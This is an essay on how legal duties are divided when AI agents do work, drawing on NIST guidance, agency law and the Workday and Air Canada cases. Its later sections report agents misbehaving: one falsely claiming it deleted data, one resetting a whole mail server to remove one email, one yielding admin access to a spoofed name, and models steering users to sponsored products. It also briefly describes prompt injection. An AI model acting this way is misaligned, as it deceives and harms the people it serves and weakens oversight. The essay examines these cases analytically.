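# Assigning Duties When an AI Agent, Not a Person, Does the Task

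## Assigning duties by task, and what an AI agent changes

Many rules and guidelines for artificial intelligence use task-based allocation, which gives each duty to whoever performs the task it concerns. Whoever trains a model documents the training data, whoever deploys a system checks that it suits the purpose, and whoever runs it watches for faults. This works well enough as long as people and companies do the tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. Because it does some of these tasks itself, it is unclear who holds the duties attached to them.

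Paying a supplier's invoice shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a furniture maker receives a bill for €4,180 from its timber supplier. A clerk compares the bill with the order and the delivery note, enters the payment in the bank's system, gets a manager's approval because the sum is over €2,000, and files the papers. The job description covers these steps, but the clerk also does a good deal that nobody wrote down. If the bill carries a new bank account number, the clerk rings the supplier, because fraudsters often send bills like that. The clerk notices if the same invoice arrives again by post, and withholds payment after hearing that half the boards arrived cracked. The clerk uses the bank login for nothing else, stops when told to, and can explain a month later why the money went out. Agency law, the law on people who act for others, would impose some of these duties even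 on a clerk who had never thought about them.

Now the firm hands the job to an AI agent. The purchasing manager types an instruction to pay the approved invoices due this week. Within a couple of minutes, the agent reads the bills in the mailbox, checks them against the orders, and pays the ones that match through the bank's software interface. It may well catch the changed account number, but that depends on the model's training, the instructions the product's maker wrote, and the records the firm connected. Several people made those choices, and none of them took over the clerk's duty to ring the supplier.

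In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain where the clerk's unwritten duties come from. A manager who delegates to a person relies on their professional training, on their knowledge of the organization that no manual contains, and on being able to ask whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has not had that professional training, and talking to it is not guaranteed to change how it behaves next time. Someone therefore has to spell out the background beforehand, in a form that the agent can follow and a person can later inspect. Baum and colleagues perhaps overstate the gap, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing has absorbed plenty about how accounts departments work. But the firm cannot count on the model to apply that knowledge to a particular payment, whereas it could more or less count on the clerk to do so.

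### The parties, and what makes a system an agent

Five kinds of party are involved in the payment. The model developer trains the underlying language model. The agent product developer builds that model into a product that can read mail and send money. The deployer, here the furniture maker, puts the agent to work under its own authority, and the user, here the purchasing manager, gives the instruction that starts the task. The timber supplier and the bank are third parties, affected by the agent without having built, deployed or instructed it. Unlike the supplier, the bank can block a payment.

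One company can fill two of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent, but the roles are often held by separate companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Authors also use different names for the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model to a particular use, and "user" for the bank or other firm that then works with it.

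To count as an agent in the index, a system had to do four things to a significant degree: make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change its surroundings through tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. Staufer and colleagues set thresholds for some of these, including at least three tool calls without help and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them by itself to reach a goal that someone has set. The agencies call such systems "SI agents" because the federal government now calls all AI "super intelligence".

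None of these definitions requires the agent to be especially clever. The furniture maker's agent matters because it can move money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, says in a November 2026 framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

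### Duties that follow the task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, divides AI work by task in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework is a voluntary guide for "AI actors", the organizations and individuals who play an active part in the life of an AI system. *Appendix A* describes what these actors do under ten headings. The right-hand column below shows how each heading applies to the invoice agent.

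| NIST's category of task | What the work includes | Who does it for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI design | Setting the system's concept and objectives; gathering data | Model developer and agent product developer |
| AI development | Building, training and calibrating models | Model developer |
| AI deployment | Piloting the system; checking that it fits older systems and the law | Agent product developer and furniture maker |
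| Operation and monitoring | Running the system; regularly assessing its output and effects | Furniture maker, and in part the agent |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Examining the system and fixing problems, at every stage | All three companies |
| Human factors | Fitting the system to the people who use it | Agent product developer |
| Domain expert | Supplying knowledge of the field | The furniture maker's accountant |
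| AI impact assessment | Assessing bias, safety, liability and security | Agent product developer and furniture maker |
| Procurement | Buying models, products or services | Agent product developer and furniture maker |
| Governance and oversight | Leading the organization and taking responsibility for it | Management of all three companies |

The furniture maker appears in seven of the ten rows even though it has never trained a model. NIST lists five other groups besides the task categories: outside suppliers, end users, affected people and communities, bodies that issue norms, such as standards organizations, and the general public.

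NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction affects one entry in the appendix, which lists diversity specialists among the people who design systems, but it does not change the division by task. NIST also has not settled who does what when an AI system causes trouble. Its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that future work should clarify.

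A voluntary framework creates no legal duties, but a legislator could attach one to each of the framework's tasks. There is a good case for doing so, because the duty would then fall on whoever does the task. If the furniture maker retrains the model on ten years of its own invoices, it is doing development work and would take on a developer's duties for that part, whatever its contract calls it. Dividing duties by task also makes it possible to keep certain jobs separate. NIST recommends that the people who verify a model not be the ones who build or use it. Bookkeepers have long had a similar rule that the person who enters a payment does not approve it, but an agent with logins for both tasks can break that rule in a single run.

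The weakness is that many actors share each task. The appendix lists evaluators and domain experts under design, deployment, and operation and monitoring. NIST's remedy is "a sense of collective responsibility" among all the actors. This is sensible advice for colleagues, but it does little to help a timber supplier recover the missing €4,180.

### Duties that follow the role

Role-based allocation instead assigns duties by the type of company. Each legal category, such as developer or deployer, carries a fixed set of duties, and a company looks up its category to learn what it must do. BSA, a trade association of business software companies, made the case for this approach in its June 2026 paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, on the principle that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". The paper covers three roles. Developers make models or systems,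 integrators build another company's model into an application, and deployers use the result for their own purposes.

BSA bases its argument on what each company can know. A developer knows how it trained its model but generally has little idea how customers will use it. An integrator knows what changes it made but usually sees neither the original training nor the later use. A deployer sees the use and is in the best position to build in human oversight, review the output and take complaints, but it typically doesn't see the training directly. BSA argues that rules that follow these lines spare companies from obligations over things they can't control, protect customers better because the best-placed company has to act, and are workable in practice. Privacy law already makes a similar distinction between the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor,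 who handles it on the controller's instructions.

The other attraction is certainty, because the furniture maker can learn its duties before it buys anything and a regulator knows which company to contact. The integrator's position is less settled, which matters here because an agent product developer is often an integrator in BSA's terms. In an earlier post, BSA (2025) argued that a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own software should not count as the model's provider, but should still pass on relevant information about its changes to the next company in the chain. That seems too little for an invoice agent, because the integrator decides whether the product can add a new payee without anyone's approval, and the furniture maker may never learn that the choice existed.

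The two approaches overlap more than their names suggest. BSA accepts that one company can be both developer and deployer, such as a security firm that writes monitoring software and runs it on its own systems. The *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) from the App Association, another industry group, matches its own list of roles to NIST's actor tasks and recommends giving responsibility to those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. The approaches differ in how they treat work that changes hands after the rules are written. BSA's examples are mostly tools whose output a person then uses, such as meeting notes, contract analysis and loan assessments, and none is an agent.

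### Three assumptions that an agent strains

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act, with its roles of provider and deployer, tacitly assumes clear lines between human actors and systems with a definite boundary. Dividing duties by task also relies on tacit assumptions, three of which may not hold for the invoice agent.

One assumption is that a person or an organization performs each task, as is true of every performer in NIST's appendix. We could keep this assumption by treating the agent as equipment, so that the furniture maker pays the bill using the agent, much as it once added up the bill using a calculator. That is surely right for simple automation, but it becomes less natural as the software takes over the choice of method. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the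 agent has. The purchasing manager chose the goal of paying the week's invoices, but nobody at the company chose to accept the new account number. A legislator can still declare that the furniture maker performed the payment, and that may be a good rule. But it needs some other justification, such as control or profit, because asking who did the work no longer gives the answer.

Task-based rules also depend on someone being able to list the tasks in advance, but an agent chooses some of its tasks as it works. If the bank rejects a transfer, the agent might register a new payee, write to the supplier for other details, or pass the problem to a second agent. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The model sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and red tie. When told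 that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Later versions did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but one at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a games console. No one listing shopkeeping tasks in advance would have included a computer program's offer to deliver goods in person. Broad categories can still cover unforeseen behaviour. NIST's testing tasks, for example, include watching for properties that emerge only in operation, so whoever is assigned that task must watch for behaviour that no one predicted. Narrow duties work less well. If a rule requires whoever changes a payee's details to ring the supplier first, it binds no one when the agent makes the change.

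Finally, the approach assumes that whoever performs a task can bear a duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that software cannot. AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, and the paper argues that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. In the paper's words, they "can only have tasks". Philosophers may dispute the moral claim, but the lack of legal personhood is enough to create a problem. If a rule assigns a duty to whoever performs the task, and software performs it, then either the duty passes to someone the rule does not name or nobody holds it.

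Employers have always been responsible for what their staff do, and Reed and colleagues find that this practice extends only partly to AI agents. An agent is harder to predict than an employee, it may tolerate risks that its user would not, and the reasons it gives for a decision need not be the real ones.

### Duty before harm, liability after it

A duty to oversee is different from liability after something goes wrong. Porter and colleagues take the distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role-responsibility is forward-looking and covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability, in their account, arises only once harm has occurred.

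If the law requires the furniture maker to set a daily limit on the agent's payments and the firm forgets, it is in breach from the first day, even if the agent never makes a mistake. But a supplier who sues the firm for negligence must show that the firm owed it a duty and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss of the kind the duty covers. A party can also be liable without being at fault. When a clerk carelessly sends money to the wrong account, the employer may owe compensation even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk properly. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Some writers use "liable" more loosely. In a post on AI policy, BSA (2025) wants companies to be liable when they fail to meet their obligations, which ties liability to the breach of a duty.

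The distinction matters because a contract can move liability without moving the ability to prevent harm. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites Treude's analysis of fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding assistants and agent tools. The providers give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. This arrangement makes sense when a programmer supervises closely, but less so when an agent plans and carries out large changes. Porter and colleagues describe the danger as a "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the claims because they are the easiest to sue. Their example is a doctor who follows a faulty recommendation at the end of a long chain of other people's decisions. The purchasing manager could likewise be made to answer for the lost money, but that would not make the next fraudulent invoice any easier to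 stop.

### Five duties and three questions

Overseeing an agent comes down to five duties, and different parties may hold them.

- Authorise the task and set limits. Someone decides that the agent may pay invoices, for which suppliers and up to what amount.
- Equip the agent. Someone chooses its model, its tools and its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let software act on a system, and gives it no more access than the task needs.
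- Watch and stop it. Someone follows what the agent does, notices when it goes wrong, and can halt it.
- Keep records. Someone preserves what the agent received, what it did and under whose authority, so that an outsider can reconstruct the payment later.
- Answer for harm. Someone explains the loss to the people who suffered it, repairs what can be repaired, and pays where the law requires. This is the duty that runs into liability.

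The OCC's bank examiners similarly look at which actions an agent may take, which controls prevent the wrong ones, who monitors it, and who is accountable for its use.

The test for each party that holds one of these duties is whether it had enough knowledge, the power to act and the time to do so. This test is the report's own, and no court or regulator applies it in this form, though its parts are familiar. Reed and colleagues, citing the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, hold that a party can be coherently accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be achievable with the holder's abilities and support. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI (2026)* sets a comparable standard for records, which must show who controlled a step, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened.

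Because agents are fast, whether a person has time to act should be a separate question. A person can approve every step only if the agent waits, and Baum and colleagues point out that an agent that always waits loses most of its usefulness. A person who reads a weekly summary sees the pattern only after the money has gone. Baum and colleagues propose doing more of the work beforehand, by setting rules and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The purchasing manager cannot catch a bad payment in the two seconds before it leaves, but the furniture maker had weeks to require a phone call for every changed account number, provided that the product allowed such a rule and someone had told the firm about it.

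The answers therefore vary with the duty as well as the party. The model developer may know that its model sometimes trusts a forged letterhead, but it never sees the invoice. The purchasing manager knows the supplier but may be unable to change what the agent can do at the bank. The agent product developer could build in a pause but doesn't know which suppliers the firm trusts. A "no" does not always excuse the party that holds the duty. A firm may not know enough because it never opened the manual, or it may have given up power it once had by giving the agent an unlimited bank login. In such cases, we have to ask what the party could have learned or kept under its control before the agent started.

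## The Workday lawsuit and the law of agency

Agency law is the obvious source of rules for work that an AI agent does for someone else. In the United States, it comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised it in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow though they do not have to. A federal lawsuit against the software company Workday now depends on a basic question of agency law, whether a vendor is the legal agent of the employers that use its screening tools.

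### How one person acts for another

An agency relationship needs consent and control. Under section 1.01, the principal shows that it wants someone to act on its behalf and subject to its control, and the legal agent agrees or simply starts the work. The furniture maker and its accounts clerk plainly meet both requirements. Control can be quite loose. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on AI vendors for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, cites official comments under which a principal keeps its right of control even if it never uses it. A person can also be a legal agent while exercising professional judgment that the principal cannot direct, as a lawyer does for a client. Under section 1.02, whether a relationship is one of agency depends on the facts, not on the label in the contract.

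Whether an act binds the principal then depends on the legal agent's authority. A legal agent has actual authority for an act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. If the purchasing manager has told the clerk to pay approved invoices of up to €2,000, the clerk has actual authority to pay €1,500 but not €5,000. Apparent authority protects outsiders who could not know about such limits. Suppose the clerk has ordered timber for years and the manager privately tells the clerk to stop. The supplier can still hold the firm to the next order, because the supplier reasonably believed, from the firm's own conduct, that the clerk could place orders. A fraudster who merely claims to work for the firm has no apparent authority, because the firm did nothing to support the claim.

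Ratification is approval of an act after it has been done. If the clerk orders oak without permission and the manager, knowing the facts, decides to keep it, the order binds the firm as though the manager had authorised it beforehand. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a businessman who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. If a human salesperson had made the mistake, a lawyer would ask whether the businessman was ratifying the quotes or whether apparent authority already bound him to them.

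Legal agents owe duties to their principals in return. Lawyers call these duties fiduciary, because they require one person to put another's interests first. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, concentrate on four of them:

- Loyalty. The legal agent acts only for the principal, so the clerk may not take a secret commission from the timber supplier.
- Care. The legal agent works with the diligence and skill that is normal for others in a similar position. Ringing the supplier about a changed account number is an example.
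- Obedience. The legal agent stays within its authority and follows lawful instructions. It has no duty to follow unlawful ones.
- Disclosure. The legal agent passes on facts that it knows, or has reason to know, the principal would want, such as the cracked boards in the last delivery.

A legal agent is liable for its own torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud, even if it was acting for someone else. The principal may also be liable. An employer is vicariously liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. Under section 7.07, a legal agent is an employee if the principal has the right to control how the agent does the work. An employee on a private errand, with no purpose of serving the employer, is outside the scope of employment. Employers are not usually vicariously liable for independent contractors, but they can be liable for their own carelessness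 in choosing or supervising them.

Only a person can be a legal agent, and a company counts as a person for this purpose. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw. The comment dates from 2006 and is qualified by the words "at present".

### Mobley v. Workday

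Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than a hundred jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. He says the requirements for one, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

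His main claims rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged forty and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He alleged some intentional discrimination and also disparate impact, meaning that the tools disproportionately turned away certain groups, whatever anyone intended. These statutes bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday calls itself a software vendor. But each statute defines "employer" to include any agent of an employer.

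Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. On those facts, Lin held that Workday's customers had delegated to it the function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview, which employers traditionally perform themselves. The rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had made the decisions. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them.

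Workday had argued that the statutes make employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable. Lin answered with a hypothetical she had put to Workday's lawyers at the hearing. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know that it does this. The employers have no intent to discriminate, so unless the vendor counts as their legal agent, no one seems to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that Congress had already dealt with this problem by putting the word "agent" in the definition.

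In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, open to applicants aged forty and over. The order allowed the lawyers to notify these applicants, who have to opt in to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, which Chang thinks could make this the largest collective ever certified. In July Lin extended the collective to cover features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, over Workday's objection that they were a separate product.

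Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute (HR Dive, 2026). She also dismissed certain California claims, but let them proceed in June after the plaintiffs added an allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she reasoned that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in the hiring process, so Workday's liability need not depend on that of its customers.

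Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's latest filings, from 10 November. Workday wants the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the great majority of them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Workday also opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

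No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The comparison between employers gives good reason not to read much into a single rejection, since most applicants hear nothing from most employers. But it doesn't compare how often older and younger applicants passed screening, which is what the age claim is about.

The software is also much less autonomous than the AI agents of 2026. It scores, ranks and perhaps rejects applications within a process the employer set up. It doesn't plan its own steps towards a goal or carry them out through other companies' products. If a court can find delegation here, it should be easier to find when an AI agent does more of the job, although it may be harder to say which job the customer delegated.

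### A test of what the vendor does

The statutes name roles, but Lin in effect applied a task-based test, deciding whether Workday held one of those roles by looking at the work it allegedly did. Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency failed because an employment agency finds candidates for employers, and he had found the jobs himself. His claim that Workday was the employers' agent survived because Workday allegedly sorted the candidates who had already applied. It made no difference that software did the sorting. Lin noted that courts in earlier cases had looked at the function the principal delegated, not how the agent carried it out.

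The judge contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the company that sells the program has taken no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither has the company that sells the email program used to send the rejections. Workday is different, according to Mobley, because its tools recommend some applicants and reject others, and do more than apply the employer's criteria by rote.

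The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, the company. Lin wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent", but she held that Workday fell within the statutory definition, and the software is not a party to the case. Software can be given tasks but not duties, and the ruling is one way around that problem. The employers delegated a task that software performed, and the duty not to discriminate fell on the software's supplier. The employers keep the same duty, as they would if they had hired an outside recruiter.

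Agency requires control, yet the employers cannot inspect Workday's models, and Lin even relied on their lack of control. An appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents, partly because employers control their supervisors closely and can correct them. Lin replied that no one had alleged such tight control over Workday. Chang tries to reconcile her reasoning with the control requirement by arguing that the employers gave up the moment-to-moment screening but kept the right of control, because they can reconfigure or disable a feature, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

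An employer's power to end the contract seems weak evidence of agency, since any customer can do that to any supplier. Its power to configure the software is more convincing, and Workday stresses that each customer turns on and sets up the features. That argument helps Workday deny that all the applicants faced one common practice, but it also makes Workday look more like a legal agent of each employer.

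Recommendations are harder to classify than outright rejections. Chang would look at how much weight recruiters give them in practice. If recruiters almost never override a score, the vendor is in effect deciding and should count as the employer's agent, but if they treat the score as one input among several, it should not. This is probably the right test for human review of any automated decision, but it means a vendor could be the legal agent of one customer and not of another because their recruiters, whom the vendor has never met, use its scores differently.

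The law of agency would be even harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent. Workday sells its features for screening applicants, so it is clear which function employers delegated to it. An employer could now give the same applications to an AI agent that also books travel and writes software, and tell it to reject the weaker half. The employer chose that task, and the agent product developer may not know that anyone is using the product to hire. Chang excludes a company that only publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the employer running the model has delegated nothing to that company. Chang also cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case in which a journalist wrote the prompt and recognised within about ninety minutes that ChatGPT's answer was false, so the user was still the one deciding. Neither example quite covers an employer that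 pays for a hosted agent and lets it reject applications that no person has read.

The ruling also depends on statutes that count an employer's agent as an employer. No similar definition would make the developer of the invoice agent liable for money sent to the wrong account, so the timber supplier would have to sue in negligence or contract.

Within employment law, Chang argues that the agency theory is fairly secure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal body that enforces these statutes, withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, but the theory relies on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on that guidance. California regulations of October 2025 define the word in much the same way, to cover anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. Chang counts Judge Lin, the California regulators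 and the plaintiffs' lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same view. They were hardly independent, since the regulators finished after Lin had ruled and the lawyers were writing for her court. The supervisors' case left open whether an outside company can be liable as an agent, so Workday could still win on appeal.

### Who holds the evidence

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show that a particular practice caused a significant difference between groups. They need records of who the applicants were and what the software did with each application, and they have struggled to get both.

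On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a company has to produce only what it controls, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) says that the customer owns the data under Workday's standard contract. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday.

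Beeler also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a published fact sheet, but she did not think that disclosing the tests' existence waived the privilege. She ordered Workday, however, to produce its government filings on its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the filings could show what it knew about possible disparities.

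According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained also lacks ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. The company told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. That may be true without ruling out age bias, because a graduation year reveals roughly how old someone is. A vendor that doesn't know applicants' ages cannot easily check whether its scores disadvantage older people.

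Set against the five oversight duties, the case looks like this:

| Duty | Employer (the deployer) | Workday (the vendor) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and set limits | Switches a feature on and configures it | Decides which settings exist |
| Equip | Supplies the job posting and collects the applications | Supplies the models that score them |
| Watch and stop | Can override a result or disable the feature, but sees only its own applicants | Serves thousands of employers, but has no right to their applicant data on demand |
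| Keep records | Owns the applicant data | Holds the bias tests, which are privileged |
| Answer for harm | Bound by the same statutes, but not sued here | Defendant, with liability undecided |

Neither the employer nor the vendor has all the knowledge that oversight requires. An employer with two hundred applicants may have too few to notice a pattern, and it cannot see the vendor's tests. The vendor could notice a pattern across many employers, but only if those employers let the vendor use their data. Time is less of a problem than with the invoice agent. A recruiter who reviewed every rejection might still miss the bias, because it shows only when someone compares many applications. A quarterly audit would be a better way to make that comparison.

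The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to keep it this way. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies using AI in hiring have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. This is sound advice for a client, but it means that the most useful record of how the tool behaves may be unavailable to everyone else when an applicant complains.

Agency law might require Workday to tell employers that a screening tool had failed a bias test. A legal agent normally owes its principal a duty of disclosure, and an employer would surely want to know about such a failure. But Lin has called Workday an agent only for the purposes of the discrimination statutes. She has not decided whether it owes its customers fiduciary duties, and a contract could limit them. Employers could instead include a right to see test results in the contract when they buy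 the software.

### A deployer that answered directly

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the deployer was the defendant, and the case was much simpler. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within ninety days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on the site explained. When Air Canada refused to pay, he brought a claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

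Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, and California has since ruled out this kind of defence in AB 316. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

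The tribunal treated the chatbot's advice as the airline's own statement, so it did not have to consider who had built the chatbot or decide whether software can be an agent. This approach is close to how the Restatement's drafters saw computer programs. If a human employee had given the same advice at a ticket desk, apparent authority would probably lead to a similar result, because the airline had put that person there to answer questions.

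Suing the deployer works well when one customer relies on one statement and loses a known sum. Moffatt could prove his case with a screenshot. Mobley would have had to sue a hundred employers, each of which might explain away its own rejection, and he would still have learned little about the tool they shared. The vendor and the employer can both be liable, since holding the vendor liable as an agent does not relieve the employer that hired it. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims tribunal's decision and binds no other court, and an airline's chatbot can do far less than an agent that spends its customer's money.

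### Treating the AI agent itself as a legal agent

In both cases the responsible party was a company. Some writers would go further and treat the AI agent itself as a legal agent, with its own authority and duties. Despite their paper's title, Desai and Riedl reject this direct approach. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, drawn from centuries of experience with human agents, and look to computer science for ways to prevent them. They argue that software doesn't have to respond to incentives and penalties as a person does, because its makers can build limits into it.

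This works best for authority. An AI agent generally reaches other companies through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. Desai and Riedl argue that such interfaces can control an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than the legal discipline of a human agent. A clerk told not to pay more than €2,000 can still do so, but the invoice agent cannot if the bank's interface refuses larger transfers. The protection depends on what is limited, however, since a cap on the amount would still allow a payment of €1,900 to a fraudster's account.

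To address misuse, Desai and Riedl rely on alignment training, which adjusts a model so that it acts on certain values and refuses certain requests. They find that developers have not yet built in loyalty or the avoidance of conflicts of interest, and they want these fiduciary ideas added. They also want AI agents to explain themselves so that the user can prevent an action or correct it afterwards. This would be a technical counterpart to the duty of disclosure.

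Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet these standards. They first object that agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on its model developer, host, product developer, tools and user. None of these parties fits the legal role of agent on its own, and the user has no contract with most of them. Outsiders can also influence an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. The agent may follow those instructions as if they came from its user.

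The analogy can hold even when an AI agent has several controllers. Agency law allows one person to serve several principals if all of them give informed consent, and it allows a legal agent to appoint subagents. Cheong and colleagues accept that human agency often involves organizations and intermediaries, with the law treating each link as a separate pair. Lin treated an employer and its vendor as one such pair. A court with the facts could do the same for the vendor and its model supplier. But this method can't give the user a clear view of influences that nobody has disclosed.

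Cheong and colleagues' objections to the duties are partly about how well current systems work. On disclosure, they cite an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its context. On care, they cite one that reset a whole mail server to delete a single email. On obedience, they cite a case in which a false display name was enough to get administrator access. Better models may fix some of this, and Cheong and colleagues say that the situation could change within a year. They also point out that AI agents have no profession to set a standard of reasonable care, as doctors and brokers do. But courts have defined reasonable care for new occupations before, and in the meantime they could ask what a competent human clerk would have done.

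Loyalty is harder to secure, because the conflict of interest can be deliberate. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when the system's instructions favoured the sponsor. Desai and Riedl propose training AI agents to be loyal, but that would not help if the company doing the training profits from disloyalty. Cheong and colleagues also want limits on an AI agent's loyalty to its user, since it might otherwise ignore safety rules. Agency law already sets such a limit, because no legal agent has to follow an unlawful instruction. It also provides a remedy for self-dealing, under which anyone who secretly profits from their position as agent can be made to give the money back, but that remedy is for use against companies, not AI agents.

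The objection about accountability is the strongest. Human agents behave partly because they can lose their money, reputation or freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. The legal scholar Noam Kolt likewise doubts that the usual monitoring and incentives will work on AI agents. Cheong and colleagues think that vicarious liability fits badly too, because courts judge the scope of employment by human failings such as fatigue, drunkenness and private motives. A drunken sailor may be within the scope of employment where a drunken truck driver is not, and it is hard to say what the software equivalent would be. One could reply that software has no private errands, so nearly everything it does with its credentials is within scope. That rule is workable, but it would make deployers liable for a great deal, and its fairness depends on how much they can control.

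Much of this objection does not apply when the legal agent is a company. Workday has assets, customers and a reputation, so a judgment against it would give it reason to change its tools. Cheong and colleagues accept that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. They want statutes that divide duties among all the firms in the chain, and suggest presumptions that resolve uncertainty against the party that controls the relevant evidence. In *Mobley*, such a presumption would count most against Workday on its bias tests and less on the applicant data, which the court has found Workday does not control.

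## Self-driving cars and the duties of the driver

Cheong and colleagues want legislators to divide duties among all the firms behind an AI agent. Some legislators have already done this for self-driving cars. A driver must steer and brake, but also stay sober, pay tolls, check the tyres, stop for the police and take responsibility for a crash. The law gave one person all these duties because one person did all the tasks. Now that software can steer, Britain, Germany and California have each had to decide who takes on the other duties.

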